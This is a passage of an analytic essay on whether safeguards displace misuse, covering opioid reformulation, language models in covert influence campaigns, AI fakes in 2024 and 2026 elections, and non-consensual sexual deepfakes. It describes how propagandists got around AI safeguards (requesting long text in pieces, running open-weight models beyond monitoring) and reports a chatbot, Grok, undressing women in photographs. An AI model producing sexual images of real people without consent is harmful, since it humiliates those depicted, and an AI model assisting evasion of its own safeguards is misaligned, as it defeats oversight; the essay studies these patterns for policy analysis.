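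Australia made the same change in April 2014 with a different result. Researchers led by the National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre in Sydney followed 606 people who had tampered with opioids. They used the new pill less, and the researchers found no evidence that they had switched to other opioids. In the wider population, opioid use kept rising at a similar rate, and hospital admissions and other measures of harm did not change. Some records did not specify which opioid a person had taken, and the manufacturer partly funded the study.

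Healio's *Tamper-resistant oxycodone does not affect overall opioid use, harm* (2018) reports that Briony Larance, who led the Australian work, and her colleagues argued that the American results were hard to attribute to the pill because so many policies had changed at once. This objection works well against simple before-and-after figures but less well against the comparison between states. Still, the Australian findings are a reason not to assume that making a pill harder to misuse will always send people to heroin.

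### How dangerous the substitute is

Even partial displacement can cancel a safeguard's benefit if the substitute is deadlier, as assassination was compared with hijacking. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15 per cent of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5 per cent of heroin users. Surveys miss many heroin users, so the heroin rate may be too high, but the figures are adequate for a rough illustration.

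Suppose that 1,000 people stop misusing painkillers. If none of them switches to heroin, there are 1.5 fewer deaths a year. If 300 switch, 1.5 of them die each year, which cancels the gain even though the other 700 use neither drug. If fentanyl then doubles the death rate among heroin users, 150 switchers are enough to cancel the gain.

A company planning a safeguard for an AI tool therefore needs to estimate both how many misusers would move to a substitute and what they would do with it. Counting only the people who give up can be misleading. By the end of 2014, the total number of Americans misusing either painkillers or heroin had probably fallen, so anyone judging the new pill by that number would have called it a success.

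## Language models and covert influence campaigns, 2019 to 2026

The airport detectors and the crush-resistant pill each closed a route that people were already using. With machine-written propaganda, the route forecasters expected stayed open and became cheaper every year. In 2019 staff at OpenAI warned that fluent text generators would lower the cost of disinformation. By 2026 fluent text cost almost nothing, but the covert campaigns that reached real audiences did so through front organisations, unwitting staff and other people's news outlets.

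### What the forecasters expected

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word of a text, but released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave four examples of possible misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

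The argument was mainly about cost. OpenAI's staff thought that text generators, together with earlier tools for faking images, audio and video, were making it cheaper to produce fake content and to run disinformation campaigns. These costs are separate, because a campaign also has to put its content in front of people who will believe it, and a text generator helps much less with that. Someone also still had to read the output and choose what to use, since GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit.

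OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, so that people could see how each version was used before a stronger one came out. The first public version had 117 million parameters. A version with 345 million followed in May, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for high-volume, low-yield work such as spam and phishing. But because GPT-2 was so unreliable, those nine months were weak evidence of what people would do with a better model.

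In January 2023, researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford published a longer forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. They expected language models to make influence operations cheaper, bring in new operators, and produce propaganda that was more persuasive and harder to detect. They also considered the spread of content, one of four stages at which they thought defenders could intervene, but the danger they set out to assess was the automated writing of convincing text.

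### The cap on GPT-3's output

When OpenAI capped the length of text from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, its staff were thinking of earlier influence operations in which people wrote long misleading articles. In effect, they imagined the same kind of operation with a language model doing the writing.

OpenAI judged the cap ineffective after a pilot study of long-form writing with a small number of customers. It gave no figures, and propagandists seem unlikely to have joined a supervised trial. The pilot therefore suggests that ordinary customers did little harm with long output, but it is weaker evidence about what a propaganda team would have done with it.

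The company did not explain in detail why it came to see short posts that amplify other content as the greater risk, but the likely reason is the number of posts required. A campaign may need only a few articles, which one person can write. Making it look as though hundreds of strangers agree with those articles takes hundreds of different comments, which a model can produce far more cheaply than people can. A cap on length does not stop short comments, and someone who wants a whole article can request it a few paragraphs at a time. Limits on how many requests a customer can make are better suited to limiting mass commenting, and OpenAI had also introduced them to curb spam and misleading content.

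The 2019 list also helps to explain the other surprises of 2022. One item covers spam for dubious medical products and another covers faked social media content, which includes short posts, so OpenAI had foreseen both kinds of misuse but given them too little weight. The list did not include role-play of racist fantasies. The closest item was abusive content to post on social media, which assumes an audience, but someone acting out a fantasy with a chatbot may not want one.

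Because of these misjudgements, OpenAI had no clear policy on some kinds of misuse, and it admitted that this had slowed its response to them.

### More text, few readers

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five campaigns that the company had disrupted in the previous three months. Two were Russian, one Chinese and one Iranian, and a commercial company in Israel ran the fifth. Short posts were common. One Russian group wrote political comments for the messaging service Telegram, and the other wrote comments in five languages for X and the humour site 9GAG. Some operators replied to their own posts to make them look popular.

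OpenAI rated the five campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a measure published by the Brookings Institution that runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored higher than 2. Category 1 campaigns stay on one platform and category 2 campaigns are active on several, but neither kind reaches authentic communities.

As expected, all five groups produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. They mixed it with older material, including manually written posts and copied memes. But they lacked distribution. The Iranian group used ChatGPT to write and translate long articles for its own website, and these were no more successful at reaching a large audience than the Russians' short comments. Text length, which had worried OpenAI in 2020, made little visible difference.

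Two years later, some operators were still flooding social media with short posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The other ordered batches of short comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy. One of its members called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for co-ordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout by the first campaign and put the second in category 1.

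The operators of the first campaign seem to have known that they lacked credible accounts and an audience. They used ChatGPT to polish work reports on how to build credible, long-lasting accounts. One report, about Facebook, recommended trustworthy personas with everyday lives, supported by paid advertising and backup accounts. The group also tried to use someone else's audience by posing as Chinese immigrants and writing to a YouTuber, urging him to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to criticise the country.

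### Borrowed names and real staff

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very likely run from Russia, that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a website that presented itself as an expert community based in Israel. The site published an index of national "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts about the site's articles. They also used it to write replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute.

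OpenAI's staff checked 36 of the articles credited to the site's experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The operators did not use ChatGPT to write the articles and did not need to, because they could already copy articles for free. Copying also gave them real scholarship, which generated text lacks.

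Other AI tools may still have been involved, even though ChatGPT was not. Some of the site's other articles looked like machine translations from a Slavic language, and OpenAI could say only that its own models had not written them.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, independently checked some of the experts listed on the institute's site. One of them, Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, said she had no connection with it. Two others had died before the institute existed. The institute rejects the charge that it is not a legitimate think tank. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of category 3, which requires some signs of reaching authentic audiences. Most of its posts drew few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

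Two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, got further. In the first, Russian operators appeared to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local people to work for it. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), these employees apparently did not know who they were working for and did their research in good faith. They seem to have produced most of the centre's material themselves.

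The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one recording in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. It circulated during anti-government protests in May, and the government denied the claim. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors.

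One of those reports described the campaign that OpenAI considers the widest-reaching it has found. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report followed, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

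The second campaign came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the US-Iran war to small and medium-sized publications. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. They also generated batches of comments in English and Persian for social media, which got few likes, views or replies.

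OpenAI's ratings rise with the credibility that each campaign managed to borrow.

| Campaign | Main uses of ChatGPT | Route to an audience | Score out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five campaigns, May 2024 | Comments, articles, translation, code | Their own accounts and websites | 2 or lower |
| Chinese "water army", June 2026 | Short comments and cartoons | Fake accounts on X | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Posts promoting the site | Copied scholarship and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
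| Iranian journalists, October 2026 | Articles, pitches and comments | About a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian front centre, October 2026 | Internal reports and some fakes | Local staff, schools and news media | 5 |

The scale itself accounts for part of this pattern, because it measures how far a story spreads and gives high scores when the press or politicians respond to it. It does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Johnson reports that the Iranian campaign scored 4, although its articles often drew few comments or reactions even after publication.

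The Iranian case is a better comparison because the same people used the same model for both articles and comments. The articles appeared in outlets that already had readers, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, while hardly anyone noticed the comments. OpenAI also compared the efforts the operators described and found that those aimed at established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

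### Why cheap text added so little

Text and credibility are complements, because propaganda needs both. Suppose that each message a campaign gets across costs *t* to write and *p* to place somewhere people will trust it. With a budget *B*, the number of messages is:

$$N = \frac{B}{t + p}$$

If writing becomes free, *N* rises to *B*/*p*, which is 1 + *t*/*p* times as many messages as before. If writing had taken $80 of every $100 spent, the campaign could now deliver five times as many messages. If it had taken only $20, the campaign could deliver 25 per cent more. The falling price of text is not enough on its own to tell which case applies.

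Nobody has published the budgets of these campaigns, but the operators' actions suggest the second situation. The Russian group discussed wage scales for its centre's employees while it had access to a model that could have written research papers for almost nothing. It was presumably paying for what generated text could not supply, such as researchers who could interview experts and who believed in the work. The Iranian campaign produced almost 100 articles in about 15 months, or six or seven a month, which one or two competent freelancers could have written.

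But AI can also make it easier to seem credible. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it had helped the Iranians write articles that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. If AI makes the text free and also reduces the cost of placing a message from $80 to $60, the campaign can place about 67 per cent more messages on the same budget, instead of 25 per cent.

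Linvill's point is a good reason not to dismiss the 2019 forecast. Misleading articles and impersonation were the first two items on OpenAI's list, and the Iranian operators combined them. The forecast was early in that respect, but it emphasized automation and volume, while the operators benefited more from better English. The outlets' vetting also mattered. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. Middle East Monitor, a site based in Britain, had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and has since removed their author pages. Checking contributors' identities would have made this route harder to use, regardless of who or what wrote the articles.

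The timing doesn't strongly support the idea that cheaper text pushed propagandists towards front organisations. OpenAI compared the Latin American centre to a Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. Russian operators already knew how to run fronts and may have carried on doing so, which looks more like initial choice than displacement. Cheaper text may have made fronts more attractive, as economists would expect if the two are complements, but showing that would require records of how campaigns divided their spending before and after 2022.

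The operators also used AI for many mundane tasks, including translating, proofreading, debugging code and writing memos to their bosses. OpenAI had foreseen some of this in 2019, but had listed writing assistants and translation as beneficial uses. Testing whether a model will write propaganda would miss most of this work, because a request to tidy up a progress report looks harmless unless the report reveals the campaign.

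### What OpenAI could and could not see

All these cases come from accounts that OpenAI caught and chose to write about. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists four more covert influence cases, alongside romance scams and other fraud. Every campaign in OpenAI's records used ChatGPT, so the records cannot show whether campaigns that use AI do better than those that don't. Operators who hid well are also missing, so the 2024 scores could be low partly because OpenAI was catching the clumsier groups, some of which had posted the model's refusal messages on social media by mistake.

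The higher scores of 2026 may partly reflect better evidence. The Russians' internal reports gave OpenAI an unusually full view of an operation whose main work took place elsewhere. The reports are also unreliable, because the operators sometimes claimed credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI sells a language model and so has an interest in finding that propagandists gained little from it, although it did publish the two high ratings.

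Journalists have independently confirmed some details, such as the school event in Peru and the articles in Middle East Monitor. Langmoen investigated one of the Iranian personas in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*. But outsiders can check only what a campaign published, and OpenAI is the only source for the claims about how its staff used ChatGPT.

The largest gap in the evidence is how propagandists use models other than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a growing number of actors who appeared to use several models. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" that emphasised running Chinese open-weight models on the operators' own computers, where no AI company can monitor their use or ban their accounts. If those operators are producing propaganda on a large scale, OpenAI's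 records would not show it. Social networks and outside researchers have a better chance of finding it, because the posts would still have to appear in public.

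## Faked media in elections, 2024 to 2026

Covert state campaigns mostly lacked an audience, but candidates and parties can buy one, so AI fakes should have had a better chance of doing damage in elections. Countries with more than half the world's population were due to vote in 2024, and at the start of that year many people expected such damage. The World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it, while commentators predicted a "deepfake deluge".

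In the United States, experts warned of deepfakes that would show candidates saying or doing things they had not, according to PolitiFact. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, many requiring labels on synthetic media published close to a vote. The expected harm was that voters would believe a realistic, hostile fake whose maker hid the use of AI.

### The 78 recorded cases

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the forecast against every case on WIRED magazine's list of known AI uses in the 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to read typed messages to voters. Campaigning was the most common use in this group, and in 19 of 22 campaign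 cases the aim seemed to be better campaign material.

For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that a similar fake made without AI, using a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In the best-known case, New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The call was a fixed recording, so a voice impersonator could have made it about as easily. Donald Trump shared images suggesting that Taylor Swift's fans supported him, and two of the images were real photographs of a Trump supporter who liked Swift. One video on WIRED's list turned out to use a hired stage actor and no AI.

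Kapoor and Narayanan had publicly predicted that AI would not cause a flood of political misinformation, so they had a stake in the result. They first wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive, an error that favoured their prediction, but they corrected it. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive cases among the 74 political ones.

A bigger worry is that the list may be incomplete. It has only 78 cases for a year of elections around the world, and a similar list that the German Marshall Fund started in September 2023 has only 133. Either there were few deepfakes or the people compiling these lists missed many. Fakes shared in private message groups would have been the hardest to find.

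### How common cheap fakes were

Other organisations counted how often people used each method. The News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. One Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. Some of these cheap fakes took almost no work. Someone slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words. Someone else cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

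These counts cover only the items that fact-checkers found, and they do not measure how many people saw each one. Fact-checkers may also have missed the best AI fakes. But for AI fakes to have been as common as cheap fakes in the American collection, the checkers would have had to miss six of every seven AI fakes while catching every cheap fake, which seems unlikely.

The people who made these fakes seem more likely to have chosen their method from the start than to have switched from another. People were slowing and recutting videos long before 2024, and most of them probably kept using a method they knew.

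### What the cost test leaves out

Kapoor and Narayanan were in effect testing substitutability by asking what the nearest equivalent to each fake would cost without AI. If the equivalent costs $300, taking AI away from someone who wants to disrupt a national election will rarely stop them, so AI adds little risk. The argument is convincing for a single recording like the Biden call.

It is weaker when someone wants many different fakes. At $300 each, 500 recordings that each mention a different town would cost $150,000 before any bulk discount. The test also covers only the cost of making something, when the maker may care more about whether it stays online. If each post costs *c* and a platform removes a share *r* of them, the cost of each post that survives is:

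$$\frac{c}{1-r}$$

Suppose a campaign pays helpers 10 cents for every comment they post. If the comments are identical and the platform removes 80 per cent of them, each comment that stays up costs the campaign 50 cents. If a chatbot rewords every comment and the platform removes only 20 per cent, each one that stays up costs 12.5 cents, so the same spending leaves four times as many comments up.

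People who do this work describe the same advantage. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports 55 interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, held around both countries' 2024 elections. An Indian influencer told the researchers that ChatGPT gave a wider variety of captions than a hired writer could. This helped when trying to make a hashtag trend, because fact-checkers notice when many accounts post the same words. Humans still did the posting because their labour was cheap. The researchers call these varied posts AIPasta, after "copypasta", the older habit of pasting one text in many places.

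They found two more gains that a cost test on individual fakes would miss. First, AI helped operations work across languages. An Indian consultant could now run teams in regions whose languages he did not speak, because his local staff used ChatGPT to translate for him. In Taiwan, fact-checkers had long recognised mainland Chinese operations by their mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones, and AI helps remove those mistakes. Second, content farms that used to produce only text had moved into video, which defenders find harder to monitor because most video platforms have no way to search for a clip's origin.

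Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that cheaper posts still compete for the same readers. That may be true, but it is a separate argument about demand, and the finding that each fake could have been made for a few hundred dollars is not evidence for it.

### How the word "deepfake" shaped preparations

Most of the people Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan were fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who try to counter propaganda. In India they also interviewed people who make political content. People working against propaganda in both places had expected hostile, deceptive fakes of candidates and events. They saw some, but they saw much more of other kinds of content. The Indian technology reporter Nilesh Christopher said that people had expected a "scorched earth future", whereas campaigns mostly used the technology to reach voters and make memes.

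The researchers sorted the fakes by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and by whether each fake promoted or attacked the person shown.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes the person | "Soft fake", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing a song | "Auth fake", such as a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's approval |
| Attacks the person | "Deep roast", such as a filter that gives the user a candidate's angry face | "Deepfake", such as a speech altered to include controversial remarks |

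Only the bottom right corner matches the 2024 forecast, but some of the others are also harmful. In Indonesia, cartoon avatars made with AI helped soften the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency. NPR (2024) reported that Golkar, a party that backed him, posted a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. The video could work without viewers believing that Suharto was alive. One Indian consultant made his images cartoonish because supporters who liked the message did not care whether the picture was real.

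Daepp and colleagues argue that the word "deepfake" led defenders to prepare for deception. Taiwanese organisations trained the public to spot signs of AI, and Indian news outlets and fact-checkers formed coalitions that had units for analysing suspected deepfakes. In both places, governments or civic groups built or bought detection software. Such software will flag a harmless dubbed speech, but it is little use against a thousand reworded comments that each look ordinary.

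Still, the researchers say that the preparations helped to limit hostile deepfakes, so the low number in 2024 may be partly due to the warnings. Nobody has measured how much the warnings contributed.

### Demand or fear

Daepp and colleagues agree with Kapoor and Narayanan that realism added little, because cheap fakes could often look real enough. The two teams disagree about why people made so few deceptive deepfakes and why those few had so little effect.

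Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the main limits on false stories are distribution and demand. False stories succeed mostly with people who already agree with them, and in a polarised country those people already get as many as they want, so more stories compete for the same attention. They add that this applies best to close races in which the main parties can reach voters about equally well.

The interviews give reason to doubt that limits on distribution held people back. Indian campaigns got around them by hiring influencers, paying content farms and sending messages directly on encrypted apps. Technically skilled people could also avoid safety filters by running open-weight models on their own machines. Daepp and colleagues think people were held back by fear of legal consequences and damage to their reputations. After a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal,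 the founder of one Indian AI company stopped making such content for a time and later added a visible watermark to his work.

Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones from ElevenLabs after it began charging for them, although the fee was only $1 a month. The researchers think the fee worked because it tied each user to an identifiable payment account. In the terms used for heroin, the effective price rose by much more than a dollar. The fact-checkers did not say where those users went, and some may have moved to a free tool.

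Fear of the law also explains why scam advertisements and sexual deepfakes spread when political ones did not. Scammers are already breaking the law, and the makers of sexual deepfakes often work where the law is unclear or rarely enforced.

But this explanation doesn't fit the cheap fakes well. A misleadingly edited video can also lead to a defamation case or ruin an influencer's reputation, yet people made many times more of these than deepfakes. A possible reply is that new laws and public anger were aimed at AI in particular, and that someone who recuts real footage can more easily claim it was a joke or a mistake, though habit may explain the difference as much as either of these.

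The interviews are limited too, because the researchers spoke to content creators only in India, and those willing to discuss their work with a Microsoft research team are probably more cautious than those who aren't. The researchers also accept that fear of legal trouble or a damaged reputation does little to deter foreign governments and anonymous troll groups.

The two teams therefore had different expectations for later elections. Daepp and colleagues expected open and promotional uses to spread, while campaigns and influencers with reputations to protect would mostly avoid hostile deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect better technology to make AI disinformation more effective, whoever used it.

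### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The next large test was the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found at least $19.7 million of spending on AI-made ads by 28 May (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By 11 October it had counted 220 such ads and more than $137 million in spending, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). After the election, the reported total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of 2024 (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

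The method gives stronger evidence that there was a rise than of how large it was. The Wesleyan Media Project followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and had its own staff look for AI visuals (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). It calls the result an undercount because many uses of AI leave no visible trace. In May 2026 the group described this count as a new line of work, so it may not have searched as thoroughly in 2024. The count also includes any ad made partly with AI, even if the AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake.

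The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October. The known AI ads therefore made up less than 3 per cent of the total.

Candidates and political groups paid for these ads openly. By October, Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81 per cent of the ads and 88 per cent of the spending. Most of the ads showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes, according to *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026). In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a made-up speech about God and gender. An outside group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more ads mocking Talarico, and PolitiFact described the figure in them as lifelike.

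Although the ads were openly sponsored, more than 70 per cent carried no disclaimer about AI. At least 29 states had laws on AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, but there was no federal rule. A label could be easy to overlook. The Express Tribune (2026) described a realistic video with the words "AI-generated" in small type in a lower corner.

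Many of these ads fall between the "deep roast" and the "deepfake" in the table. The face and voice are realistic, but a politician writing in a Bible with a crayon is plainly a joke to many viewers. Someone who only half-watches the ad may take the speech for real. The two-way division does not allow for an ad that can be obviously fake to some voters but not to others.

### How the earlier theories fared

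The midterms are partial evidence against Daepp and colleagues' theory. Candidates for high office have reputations to protect and are easy to sue, yet they paid for lifelike attacks on their opponents, usually without a label. But the theory helps explain why Republicans did this more than Democrats, since concern for reputation seems to have held back Democrats, whose voters would have minded. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republicans view the technology more favourably and that their voters are more likely to respond neutrally or positively to AI ads. Democrats mostly avoided such ads and attacked Republicans for using them, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

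The few-hundred-dollar estimate may not carry over to 2026 either. A sponsor without AI could have hired an actor to play Talarico, but viewers would have known it wasn't him. Showing a convincing Talarico in an invented scene would have required a visual-effects team, which costs far more than a few hundred dollars. AI therefore has an advantage in what an ad can show, but probably not much of one in price. Spending on the 220 ads averaged about $620,000 each, most of it presumably for airtime, so even a $20,000 saving on production would be only about 3 per cent.

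### Whether the ads changed votes

NPR titled its post-election report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race. The party that bought most of the AI ads suffered what NPR called bruising losses up and down the ballot. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

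These results make it hard to believe that AI ads were decisive. The ads may still have had some effect, because Talarico might have won by more without them. A party can also lose nationally for reasons unrelated to its advertising, and less than 3 per cent of ad spending was unlikely to outweigh everything else. A better test would compare districts that saw many AI ads with similar districts that saw few, much as the OxyContin research compared states. It would also have to allow for campaigns choosing to run such ads where they were already in trouble.

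An ad may affect voters without fooling them. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people who know a clip is synthetic can still come away with bad feelings about the person in it. Viewers may also dislike the ad itself. A study reported in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) found that consumers tended to prefer ads made by people, though liking an ad does not reliably predict how someone will vote.

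Nathaniel Persily, also quoted by Axios, worries more that politicians will dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan, though sceptical, also consider this a real danger. A list of fakes cannot measure this problem because the recordings are genuine.

### Early, wrong or rerouted

The 2024 forecast was early about the technology. Lifelike videos of candidates saying things they never said were rare in American advertising in 2024 but common by 2026. Anyone who abandoned the forecast because so few appeared in 2024 would have been unprepared when they became common.

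The forecasts were less accurate about who would use the technology and how. Much of the worry had been that AI would let volunteers and other small groups do what only governments could do before. In 2026 the heaviest known users were established campaigns, which bought ordinary ads and put their names on them. Detection software is of limited use against such ads because the sponsor is known and may readily admit to using AI, so rules on labelling and defamation matter more.

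There is still no good evidence that AI fakes deceived enough voters to change a major result. The midterms therefore only partly support the original forecast. They look mostly like a case of the same technology being used by a different actor through a different channel.

Even the harm from that new route is uncertain, because the Wesleyan count covers AI ads but leaves out misleading ads made in other ways. Landes's count of hijackings has the same kind of gap. Campaigns were quoting opponents out of context long before they could generate a speech with AI. If the $187 million in AI ads mostly replaced equally dishonest attack ads, voters didn't see much more deception than before. To find out, researchers would need to count every ad that misrepresents an opponent's words, with or without AI, and compare 2026 with earlier midterms.

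## Sexual images made without consent

*The State of Deepfakes* (2019), a report by the security company Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent as pornography made without consent. Many of the people who prepared for deepfakes over the next five years still worried mainly about faked speeches by politicians, although politics has never been the main use of deepfakes. Meanwhile, sexual fakes became much easier to make. In 2019, making one took skill or a hired specialist, but for about nine days around New Year 2026, anyone on a large social network could get one free by replying to a photograph.

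### Who gave warning

People who study abuse saw the danger early. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who argued that a faked sex video takes over a person's sexual identity even though the body in it is someone else's. She also warned that employers may reject women because of what a search for their names brings up. Journalists gave a more specific warning seven months before the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok was undressing women in photographs.

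Lawmakers also responded to the problem. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that 48 American states had some law on sharing intimate images without consent by 2023. Congress failed to pass national bills in 2023 and 2024 but passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which bans publishing such images, real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A year later, Congress still had not passed an equivalent rule for AI campaign ads. The imbalance was therefore more in what people expected and which defences they built than in the law.

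The warnings probably carried less weight partly because the two harms work differently. A faked speech does its damage by fooling people, so defenders concentrated on detecting fakes. A sexual fake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake, and even a perfect detector would not prevent that. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) notes that many of these images carry a watermark, an "AI-generated" label or a caption denying that they show the real person.

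The evidence was also scattered. Daepp and colleagues point out that researchers who study deepfake makers through message boards had focused on sexual images and fraud, because those had large public communities to observe. Their work showed what most makers were doing, but it was of little use to someone worried about an election.

Victims had little power to make companies act. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes a 2024 audit in which researchers reported intimate images to X. In three weeks, X removed none of the images reported through its form for non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement, presumably because copyright law already gave it a reason to.

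### From skilled work to 31 cents an image

Sexual fakes are much older than AI. People once taped faces cut from magazines onto other bodies, and later used Photoshop, where the result depended on their skill. Face-swapping software, used for sexual fakes since 2017, made convincing video possible but still took some technical ability, so a few makers supplied a large audience. When Reddit banned its deepfake forum, a site called MrDeepfakes opened within a week. At its peak in 2023 it hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, and one study found only 1,880 contributors. People without the skill could pay someone who had it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* reports more than 1,700 paid services for making deepfakes.

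"Nudify" apps and websites let users make sexual images by uploading a photograph, work that once required a specialist. Gibson and colleagues examined 20 of these sites in July 2024, which they found through lists from campaign groups and "top apps" articles. They recorded what each site advertised and charged but uploaded no photographs, so they did not test how well the sites worked. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women. Half never stated that the user needed the consent of the person shown, and only seven mentioned it anywhere outside the terms of service.

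On the 19 automated sites, the cheapest paid plan cost an average of 31 cents an image, ranging from 6 cents to $1. The remaining site still employed human "experts" and charged $20, about 65 times that average.

The fall in price probably also changed who was at risk. One skilled maker can serve the thousands of strangers who may want to see a fake of a film star, but hardly anyone outside a school wants a fake of a particular pupil, so few people will make one until it takes almost no money or effort. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 sexual fakes on the anonymous forum 4chan and found that 55.8 per cent of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier studies. Those studies looked at dedicated deepfake sites and collections of models, so some of the difference comes from looking in a different place. But Cuevas and Horta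 Ribeiro also found many targets who were not celebrities on 4chan's board for adult requests. Of the 1,000 opening posts they read, 86 per cent asked for a sexual fake, often of someone the poster described as a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate.

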